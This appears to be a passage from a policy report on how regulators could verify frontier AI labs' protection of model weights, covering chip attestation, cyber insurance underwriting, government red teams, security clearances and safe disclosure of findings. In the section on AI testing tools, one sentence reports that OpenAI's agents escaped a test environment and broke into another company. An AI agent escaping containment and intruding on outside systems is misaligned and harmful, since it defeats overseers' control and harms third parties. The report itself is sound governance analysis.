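These certificates help only if the regulator trusts whoever signs them. If a lab signs for its own chips, the regulator is still relying on the lab's word. An inspector who has sealed the servers could sign instead. So could a cloud company, but it would not be fully independent if it had invested in the lab.

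### How ready each component is

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none adequate against an operator with a state's resources who was determined to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it. Chips with this feature are already on sale, but a regulator must be able to trust their reports even if the chips' owner is dishonest.

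Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chips. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. However, MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says that using these proofs slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) mentions checks that need less computation, but their guarantees are only statistical. Even a perfect proof would not show whether anyone had stolen the model.

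*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining independent kinds of evidence, including network taps and sensors outside the chips. This seems sensible after the 2025 attacks, because a meter on a cable doesn't depend on a chip's secret key.

| Component | Readiness in late 2026 | What is missing for checking a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | In everyday use for website certificates | A block on unlogged access to weights; people who read the log |
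| Attested servers that run models | On sale; Ansari expects wider integration to take two to three years | Adoption by the largest labs; coverage of training and research |
| Attestation that holds up against a dishonest owner | Needs research | Chips that resist physical attack |
| A signed certificate for each answer | Needs research, perhaps five to ten years by Ansari's scale | A working product |
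| Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models | Needs research | Much faster proofs |
| Limits on outgoing data | In use at Anthropic | Published caps; readings by outsiders |
| A traffic recorder that both sides can check | Designed but not yet tested | A working device; inspection for other routes out |
| Weights locked to approved hardware | Published standard | A demonstration on real chips |

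The last row refers to a standard from the security company OPAQUE. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence.

Even with all these components, checking a lab's overall security would still be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre can prevent chip theft, but may find it harder to verify the much higher security needed for weights.

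A regulator could still ask for signed log roots now. A year of hourly roots with their signatures takes up less than a megabyte and reveals almost nothing to a spy. If a breach were discovered later, investigators could use the roots to check whether anyone had rewritten the lab's records after the roots were submitted.

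## Insurance underwriting as a private check

An insurer that misjudges a client's security may have to pay for the client's next breach, so it has a financial reason to examine the client carefully. An auditor paid by the client may lack that reason.

### How a cyber insurer examines a client

A company that wants cyber insurance fills in a form about its data, past incidents and security controls, and a senior manager signs it. The insurer may also scan the company's internet-facing systems. For a large policy, the insurer's underwriters usually interview the company's security team. The underwriters then decide whether to offer cover, on what conditions and at what price. If the company later makes a claim, investigators find out which security controls it had in place.

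| Step | What the insurer learns | What it could miss at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | The client's own account of its controls | A copy of the weights that the lab forgot or left out |
| Outside scan | Flaws in systems that face the internet | The internal servers that store the weights |
| Interview | How security managers explain their controls | Workarounds that only engineers know about |
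| Conditions of cover | Whether the client accepts a requirement | Whether the client keeps to it |
| Investigation after a claim | Which controls were in place during the attack | Everything, if the lab never detects the theft |

Early cyber insurers examined applicants more closely than today's insurers, who often start from the application form alone. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes applicants handing over the results of intrusion tests and the résumés of senior managers. Insurers then checked buildings, hiring procedures and networks before offering cover.

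An applicant's answers to an insurer's security questions can change its premium. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, reproduces a Californian insurer's schedule that asks whether the client has a security policy and whether it reviews that policy every year. Two yeses multiply the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and two noes by 1.10 to 1.20, so the premium can be up to a third lower with the best answers than with the worst. However, a company that is careless about security can still write a security policy and review it every year.

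### Travelers v. International Control Services

In March 2022 the president of International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, signed an insurance application. The application stated that ICS used multifactor authentication for administrators' access, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers issued the company a $1 million policy (Reed Smith, 2022). Ransomware hit ICS in May. Travelers alleged that the investigation of the attack found multifactor authentication only on the company's firewall.

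Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy from its first day, so that it would owe nothing for the attack. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the two sides jointly asked the court for that cancellation in late August. Because they agreed, no judge had to decide whether ICS's statement was false.

The threat of cancellation gives a company a reason to fill in its form truthfully, but the case also shows how little an insurer may check beforehand. ICS had told Travelers that hackers attacked it in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password, and that it had since improved its security. Travelers apparently accepted this without the obvious test of whether administrators now needed a second proof of identity. Data Center Knowledge's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* suggested that the case could change how underwriters evaluate such statements.

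Cancellation would be a weak threat to a lab. In the worked example, a careless lab has a detected breach in 3% of years. If every detected breach led to a claim and the insurer cancelled $300 million of cover each time, lying on the form would cost the lab $9 million a year on average, while carelessness saves it $100 million.

### Does underwriting track security, or improve it?

Romanosky and colleagues studied documents insurers filed with American state regulators between 2007 and 2017. Their presentation covers more than 180 filings, including 69 sets of coverage terms, 44 security questionnaires and 96 price schedules. The published version covers 235 filings, according to AFCEA. The presentation carries the name of RAND's Institute for Civil Justice and lists no outside funder.

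The researchers thought the questionnaires asked reasonable questions but insurers priced the risk poorly. One insurer said it set its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors", which the researchers translated as "We're using someone else's guess." Another multiplied a 0.20% chance of a computer attack by an average loss of $49,800, then added a margin to get a premium of $153. It charged every client the same premium, regardless of their security. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017), many policies used flat rates, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of security controls.

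In *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of people who work in underwriting and claims, participants said that judging a client's security was always partly subjective. Their answers suggested that the need to win business sometimes outweighed careful underwriting. An insurer that asks harder questions than its rivals can lose the client to them, much as a strict scanning company could lose the shops in the card experiment.

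Insurers and brokers have since collected better data. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. It found that companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident. Companies that used multifactor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. The insurer Coalition reported that clients with one type of Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Both companies sell services that depend on such data, and neither result proves causation, because a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. The claims also result mostly from attacks by criminals who want money, so they are weak evidence about attacks by spies.

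Academic researchers doubt that insurance has raised security much. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore called cyber insurance "a weak form of governance at present" in a review quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance*. They found that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts and that discounts gave only a marginal incentive to invest in security. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, who held interviews and workshops in Britain in 2020 and 2021, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

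These reviews are a few years old, and most insurers had started requiring multifactor authentication by the time of the Travelers case. Insurance has probably helped spread a few such basic controls among ordinary companies. Leading labs should already have them, since RAND lists multifactor authentication at SL1.

### What cover the labs have

OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source said the figure was much lower. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said that insurers lacked the capacity to cover the companies that supply AI models. In remarks quoted by Asianet Newsable, he said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI company that became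 a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic similarly admitted that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised some compensation to others with no upper limit.

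Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that both labs have considered using investors' money in place of insurance. OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive may be a sensible way to save for losses, but it is not an independent check, because the lab would be examining itself.

Meanwhile, ordinary policies are covering less. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI risks from policies faster than they were adding coverage for them. Her company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risks, so it benefits if they think they need more, but others report the same trend. Jergler (2026) wrote in July, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks.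 In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean. If a policy excludes any loss "arising out of" AI, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies to claims from people harmed by a stolen model.

Some new products combine certification with insurance. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents, has auditors test products against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. The insurer therefore gets a test result as well as an application form. But the standard mainly covers how agents behave in business use, so a certificate would be little evidence of how well a lab guards its model weights.

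### Losses that insurers have little reason to measure

An insurer cares about the losses it has to pay. According to Romanosky and colleagues, cyber policies commonly cover lost business income, forensic investigation, notices to people whose data was stolen, public relations, and legal claims. If a spy only copies a lab's weights, the lab's business carries on and it may have no customers to notify. The insured loss could be little more than the investigators' bill, even if the thief later uses the model to kill people. The insurer would then have more reason to check the lab's billing system, where an outage is expensive, than its weight storage.

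Underwriting is an even weaker check on security against attacks by states. Romanosky and colleagues list acts of war or terrorism among the common exclusions. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

The scope of war exclusions is uncertain. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that a traditional war exclusion did not apply to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that the US government blamed on Russia's military and that cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Since 2023 the London insurance market Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. A quiet theft of model weights might not cause that kind of harm, so a policy could still cover it.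 Either way, the insurer would have little reason to measure a lab's defences against spies, because the theft would be excluded or the insured loss would be small.

Insurers also have too few labs to learn from. Suppose they cover five labs for ten years and receive no claims for stolen weights. Applying the formula for clean red-team results to these 50 lab-years gives an upper bound of 5.8% on a lab's yearly chance of a claim. The fair price of $1 billion of cover, before the insurer's costs, could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $58 million a year.

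The labs' risks are also correlated. Several labs rent servers from the same few cloud companies, so one flaw could expose several sets of weights at once. One participant in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* said that an insurer with a thousand policies needs to know whether all its clients depend on Amazon's cloud. Insurers normally cope with large losses by spreading them over many unrelated clients, which they can't do here.

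### Compulsory cover with high limits

A government could require labs to buy enough liability insurance to give an insurer a financial stake in preventing the theft of model weights. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed compulsory cover for AI developers, citing nuclear power as a precedent. His 2025 article calls for a narrow mandate, covering only the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. It proposes that a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), cover the few major developers, and that labs be barred from using pure captives (insurers owned by the company they insure). Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the article.

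He argues that a single insurer providing compulsory cover would act like an inspector. It could monitor labs, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and reject claims from labs that broke the terms. It would also avoid two problems common among competing insurers, which often neglect safety research because rivals can copy the results and avoid strict rules because clients can leave.

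The worked example shows why high limits matter. Suppose a lab must carry $20 billion of cover, and victims win the full amount after half of all breaches. The insurer should expect to pay $1 billion a year for a careless lab (10% × 0.5 × $20 billion) and $400 million for a careful one (4% × 0.5 × $20 billion). If premiums match these expected payouts, carelessness adds $600 million to the lab's premium and saves $100 million elsewhere. Being careful saves the lab money overall as long as victims win the full amount after more than one breach in twelve. With $300 million of cover, the premiums would differ by only $18 million even if every breach led to a full claim, so carelessness would still cost the lab less.

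All of this depends on whether the insurer can tell the two labs apart. If it charged both $700 million, being careful would not reduce a lab's premium, and a lab with full cover would have less reason to avoid a breach than one with no insurance. The insurer could afford to check, because even a continuous audit costing several million dollars a year would be only about 1% of the careful lab's premium.

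The main objection is that insurers have neither enough capital nor enough knowledge. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion, well below the $50 billion of harm in the worked example. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that the record of cyber insurance counts against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. That record does suggest that having money at risk isn't enough to make insurers good examiners. A specialised insurer might do better, since it would have only a few clients and far more at stake with each, but it would have to compete with everyone else for scarce security experts.

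Large labs may also need the financial threat less than small ones. Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, but that smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. For the four large companies, he saw more value in correcting other problems, such as overconfidence and the race for market share. He listed Anthropic as an uncertain case, and it has since reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026.

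Ownership by the labs could make a mutual insurer's inspections stricter or more lenient. Each member of a mutual pays towards the others' losses, so it has a reason to want them examined strictly. But all the members would prefer cheap and convenient inspections. The Nuclear Energy Institute's choice of mock attackers illustrates the risk of letting an industry supply its own examiners.

A mandate would also fail without two changes to the law. Courts may not hold a lab liable for crimes that a thief commits with its model, and if the lab isn't liable, its insurer has nothing to pay. Trout favours no-fault liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the lab was careless. The mandate would also have to forbid insurers from excluding attacks by states. Even the American nuclear scheme excludes acts of war, and an insurer might refuse to cover a lab against attacks by intelligence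 services at any price. A refusal would still be informative if the insurer had to explain it to the regulator.

Regulators could use existing insurance without waiting for a mandate by asking labs for their signed applications, any conditions or refusals from insurers, and the insurers' inspection reports. A lab has a reason to exaggerate its security to an insurer and perhaps a different reason to be vague with a regulator, so an auditor could investigate where the two accounts differ.

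## Who can test a lab against a state attacker

An insurer can ask whether a lab has withstood a serious attack, but someone else has to stage it. Testers who imitate an intelligence service need skill at breaking into well-defended networks, secret intelligence about how foreign spies work, legal authority to attack the lab, and enough independence to report what they find.

No existing organisation has all four. The ratings in the table are judgements based on public information.

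| Candidate | Skill | Secret intelligence | Authority to attack a lab | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency | High | Extensive | Only with the lab's consent | Part of the Pentagon, which buys AI from some labs and is in a dispute with one |
| CISA | High, but it has lost staff | Some | Only with the lab's consent | Civilian agency with no known stake in the labs |
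| US military red teams | High | Some, from intelligence agencies | Only with the lab's consent | Part of the Pentagon |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department | Tests AI models; no known record of attacking networks | Probably some | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Its department also promotes American AI and controls exports |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | High | Extensive, as part of the spy agency GCHQ | Only with the lab's consent | Belongs to a foreign spy agency, from an American lab's viewpoint |
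| UK AI Security Institute | High at measuring how well models hack; less known about networks | Probably some | None; relies on voluntary agreements | A government body that depends on labs for access |
| Commercial testers | Varies widely | None they may use for an ordinary client | A contract with the lab | The lab chooses and pays them |
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR | Mostly in how models behave | None | An agreement with the lab | Often unpaid by the lab, but some have close social ties to its staff |

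### What classified intelligence adds

Intelligence agencies learn about foreign hackers partly by spying on them. They may know which labs a foreign service is targeting, which unpublished software flaws it can exploit and how it hides once inside a network. They keep much of this secret because the service would change its methods if it found out what they knew.

Commercial testers have to work largely from published reports, which describe intrusions that somebody caught. Testers who copy the BRICKSTORM intruders, for example, are using methods that were often a year old when the published account appeared. Suppose a state has 20 workable ways into a lab and the public knows about 12 of them. If the lab blocks those 12, it will pass every test by testers without security clearances and still be open to the other eight. Some commercial testers used to work for intelligence agencies, but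 they are not allowed to use the secrets they learned there for a private client.

Some government red teams can use such secrets, as Mitch and colleagues point out. The Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program, for example, works with several intelligence agencies to imitate foreign hackers more realistically. Government teams can also test for longer. CISA spent about eight months on the federal agency, whereas commercial exercises typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues' review of testing companies' websites.

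Even a government team may hold back its best attacks during a test. The NSA uses unpublished software flaws for spying, and if it used one in a test, the lab could record it and tell the software's supplier, who would fix it. A clean result could therefore overstate how well the lab would withstand a foreign agency that did use its best attacks.

Classified intelligence is most useful to testers when ordinary methods no longer work. CISA's team got into the federal agency through an unpatched server, and Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems without any known help from an intelligence agency. It would make sense to reserve government teams for labs that have already withstood tests by good commercial teams.

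### How many government testers there are

In March 2025 Christopher Chenoweth, a contractor who tested systems for CISA, wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had cut "our entire red team and all support roles – over 100 people impacted". He said DOGE cut a second CISA red team the following week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*. CISA replied that it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication, and had not "laid off" its red team. It said that no CISA employee had lost a job as a result and that its red teams were still working without interruption.

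Both accounts could be true, because contractors are not CISA employees. But CISA didn't say in its reply how many testers remained, and Mitch and colleagues concluded that the number had fallen.

The agency as a whole has also shrunk. At least 998 employees quit, lost their jobs or moved elsewhere in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's acting director nevertheless said at the time, "we have the staff that we need." *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that his successor, Nick Andersen, planned to hire 300 people to fill gaps. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that about 250 prospective hires were still awaiting clearance by September 2026. They would replace only about a quarter of the people who left, and it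 is unclear how many would join a red team.

No comparable public figures seem to exist for the NSA or the military. Mitch and colleagues say that government red teams struggle to recruit and keep staff and are in high demand within the Pentagon.

RAND's standard state operation involves 100 specialists for a year, so imitating one in full against a single lab would take a team about the size of the one Chenoweth described. A smaller exercise might use ten people for eight months. At that size, testing each of the six companies that signed the White House accord once a year would take about 40 full-time testers. That seems affordable, but each exercise would involve only about a fifteenth as much work as the state operation.

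Accredited assessors can't easily test a lab against a state attacker. The 92 firms authorised to assess Pentagon contractors in December 2025 check whether security controls are in place, which is a different skill from defeating them. Britain's CHECK scheme is a closer match, because the NCSC approves companies to test government systems with security-cleared staff. A regulator could hire companies like these, so that they worked for the government instead of the lab, and give them intelligence for a particular test.

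### Clearances and citizenship

A personal clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information. An employer sponsors the applicant, who fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. An official then decides whether the risk is acceptable. After that, the government keeps running automated checks for new problems, such as an arrest or a large debt.

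The recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported these average waits, in days, for employees of Pentagon contractors in 2026:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

A tester who applied for a Top Secret clearance today would therefore wait about eight months, by which time the lab might have replaced its best model. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. It gives a time of only 60 days for Top Secret investigations, but that excludes the slowest tenth of cases. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process.

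Some of the lab's staff would also need clearances if the testers' report contained classified details. Clearances are generally limited to US citizens, and labs employ many foreign researchers. Suppose 40% of a lab's engineers are foreign nationals and a repair needs five particular specialists. If nationality is unrelated to speciality, the chance that all five are citizens is about 8%. Otherwise, the lab would have to reassign the work or ask the government for an unclassified summary, which might omit what the engineers most need to know.

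Mitch and colleagues suggest two lighter kinds of vetting to help labs guard against spies on their staff:

- The government could carry out parts of a background investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The lab would decide what to do with the results. This could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority.
- Labs could submit the names of people seeking sensitive jobs and get back a simple pass or fail. A former programme for chemical plants worked in a similar way and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

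Lighter vetting would not let anyone read classified intelligence, so it does little to solve the shortage of cleared testers. It could also harm innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, two of them spies, and the screening catches one spy and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 51 people, 50 of them innocent, and the lab could not tell from a bare "fail" which one was the spy. The screening would probably also miss an employee with a clean record who decided to sell the weights for money.

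### RAND's regulator and the voluntary alternative

Mitch and colleagues propose a statutory regulator that would give government testers the authority they lack. Congress would turn CAISI into an AI Safety and Security Institute, overseen by five directors appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The institute would sort developers into three tiers by how much computation they use to train their models. The proposal's example threshold for the top tier is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which the leading labs' newest models probably exceed.

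Labs in the top tier would have to show that they could keep state attackers from stealing or tampering with their weights. Teams from the NSA or CISA could test this by attacking the labs and reporting the results to the institute. The standards would roughly match RAND's SL3 and SL4, so a lab that met them might still fail to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

A lab that failed would get a repair plan, with deadlines of perhaps 30 days for critical problems and 90 days for moderate ones. It would pay a fine only if it didn't carry out the plan. A careless lab could therefore wait for the testers and then fix only what they found. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a lab's total fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $650 million if its revenue continued at the rate of early 2026. This is well above the $200 million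 penalty the worked example required for failing a professional red-team test, so the cap would also allow a regulator to fine labs for elementary weaknesses they should have found themselves.

A milder option is for the NSA, CISA or military teams to test labs that volunteer. These agencies already offer free tests to some defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A lab could begin with a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, in which the attackers explain each step to the defenders as they take it. This is a good way to improve defences and build trust but, as with any announced test, a regulator would learn little about whether the lab could detect a real attack. The most careless labs might also never volunteer.

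Other proposals rely less on government attackers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside labs. Defence and intelligence agencies, NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories would help to set the standards. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a draft bill in the House of Representatives would require outside audits, but Congress is unlikely to pass any sweeping AI law in 2026.

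### Why a lab might refuse

Labs have some good reasons to keep government testers out. Mitch and colleagues mention trade secrets, duties to protect customers' data, disruption during testing, and the risk that any weakness found would bring more government scrutiny. Foreign customers might also object to an American spy agency working inside systems that handle their data, even under strict rules.

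Government agencies can also have conflicting roles. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which might be testing a lab's security while buying its models or fighting it in court. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's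 speech.

If an NSA team had broken into Anthropic in a test during this dispute, the Pentagon could have cited the result as further evidence against the company. Nobody has shown that the NSA would misuse a test in this way, but Anthropic would have had reason to worry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a related concern about the NSA's power to decide which AI models the government should examine. He warned that the government could "weaponize" that power against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

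Moving the tests to a civilian department would not remove the conflict. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. RAND's regulator would sit in that department. A law requiring tests should therefore bar officials from using the results in contract disputes or for unrelated enforcement, and let labs appeal to a court. Intelligence agencies could supply methods and people while a separate regulator kept the findings. British testers would have no part in the Pentagon dispute, but the US government might object to a foreign agency probing an American lab, and labs might have similar fears about GCHQ.

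### What the 2026 early-access framework tests

The federal government already has a voluntary arrangement for examining advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

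The order does not call for tests of how well labs guard their weights, and it mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's own access to the models. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests the administration finalised in August also measure hacking capabilities. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, Conner noted, so it could contain security requirements that outsiders haven't seen. Still, nothing public suggests that participating labs must let anyone try to steal their weights.

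The results could help the people who design such attempts. If a model can find and exploit flaws that used to take a skilled team months, testers should assume that state attackers will soon have something similar. But if the government received copies of the weights, instead of using the models through an interface, its computers would become another target for thieves.

### How far AI tools ease the shortage

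AI tools already do some of the work of skilled testers, as Mythos did when it found flaws in sensitive government systems. They make it easier for a small team to search a lab's code and try many routes into its network. But finding flaws is only part of a red-team exercise. If it took 40% of a team's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole exercise would take 36% less time. The same team could then run about 56% more exercises a year, and six labs would need about 26 testers instead of 40.

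People still have to agree on the rules, supervise the AI tools and interpret the results. Supervision is essential because OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and broken into another company. AI tools also can't supply secret intelligence they haven't been given, or the legal authority to attack a lab.

The labs under test make some of the best testing tools. O'Brien reported that Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, then added 150 organisations in June 2026. A tester who depends on a lab's model may hesitate to criticise that lab, and the lab could see much of the attack in its usage records. A regulator could require labs to provide their most capable models, including unreleased ones, on computers that the testers control. Those computers would need protection as strong as the lab's own.

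## Sharing findings without helping attackers

Testers who reach a lab's weights have to report how they did it, or the lab can't fix the weaknesses. The same report would save a spy months of work. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 6% with three copies and 33% with twenty. But if only the lab and the testers hold copies, everyone else has to take their word for what the report contains.

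Attackers also target examiners. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up charges on it. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

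### The break-in at CISA's chemical-security database

From 2007 to 2023, American plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to tell the government what they held, where they were vulnerable and how they protected themselves. They also submitted personal details of staff and visitors for terrorism checks. All of this went into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, so one system held the security weaknesses of plants across the country.

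Hackers attacked the system between 23 and 26 January 2024 through a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti. CISA already knew about the danger, because on 19 January it had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices. It was also still storing plants' plans six months after the programme's legal authority to require them lapsed in July 2023.

In a letter to the plants, CISA (2024) wrote that the hackers might have had access to the chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, vetting records and user accounts. The hackers had installed a tool for running commands on the Ivanti device and used it several times over two days, but investigators found no sign that they got beyond the device or removed data. CISA had also encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the hackers' reach. This is fairly reassuring, but it does not prove that nothing was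 stolen.

CISA took the system offline on the day it noticed the intrusion, but its letter telling people what had been at risk is dated 20 June, 146 days later. The press had reported the attack in March. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that the number of people and organisations potentially affected made this a "major incident" under federal law. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning voluntarily.

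A regulator of AI labs could avoid some of this by storing less, keeping encryption keys on a separate system and deleting findings once they are no longer needed. It should also decide in advance how to warn everyone affected.

### Legal secrecy

Sensitive but unclassified details of how American nuclear plants are defended belong to a special category called safeguards information. People may see it only if they need it for their work and pass a background check that includes their criminal record. They must lock up unattended documents and keep files off computer networks that unauthorised people can use. The rules bind the plants as well as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar category for AI would have an advantage for labs with many foreign engineers, because access to safeguards information does not require a security clearance, but Congress would have to create it.

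The NRC normally publishes the cover letter of a security inspection report and withholds the rest. The public learns which plant was inspected and whether inspectors found a problem, but not how to exploit it. CISA, by contrast, describes the attacks in its red-team exercises in detail without naming the target. CISA's approach would work less well for frontier labs, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one was involved.

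Public-records laws create another risk, since anyone can request documents that a government agency holds. SB 53 exempts incident reports, covered employees' reports, and labs' summaries of risks from internal use of models from these laws. California officials must also consider the danger to a lab's cybersecurity before sharing its incident reports with other agencies. The exemptions prevent journalists and competitors from obtaining the files through records requests, but they don't stop hackers. The chemical plants' plans were also legally protected from disclosure.

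The federal programme for protected critical-infrastructure information goes further. A company voluntarily gives security information to CISA, which shares it only with trained people who need it. Federal and state public-records laws can't force its release, and regulators and people suing the company generally can't use the submission against it. This encourages candour, but the programme is a poor basis for enforcement because a regulator that wanted to penalise a lab would have to obtain the same facts separately.

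### Repairing first, publishing later

People who find software flaws usually tell the supplier privately and set a deadline for publication. Without a deadline, a supplier could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for previously unknown flaws, gives suppliers 90 days. If the supplier fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update.

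In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the supplier. The announcement names the supplier, the product and the date the deadline expires, but leaves out the technical details. Something similar could work for labs, but with a different penalty for lateness. Moving weights to an isolated network could take a year, and publishing how to reach them after 90 days would mainly help thieves. The regulator should instead publish that the lab missed its deadline.

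Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must use a common platform to send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and more information within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty covers products sold in the EU, so a weakness in a lab's own storage for model weights would usually fall outside it.

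Dozens of security researchers and executives objected to an earlier draft in 2023. They warned that many government agencies would see a running list of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could use for spying. They wanted companies to report flaws only after a fix was available, and they called for a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

The final law partly answers the objection. The first two notices need only general information about the flaw, and a national team can delay passing a notice on in exceptional cases. But a thief can learn where to look from even a vague notice, and can get many companies' notices by breaking into one central store instead of each company. The objection would be even stronger for a database of labs' weaknesses, since every entry could lead to something worth stealing.

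### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluators who entered the labs in 2026 had to negotiate what they could publish. They mostly study how models behave, but the same terms could apply to a security audit.

| Evaluation | What the lab may remove | What the evaluator may disclose about the removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anything; Anthropic could also veto publication | METR stated that Anthropic removed nothing |
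| METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used this right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
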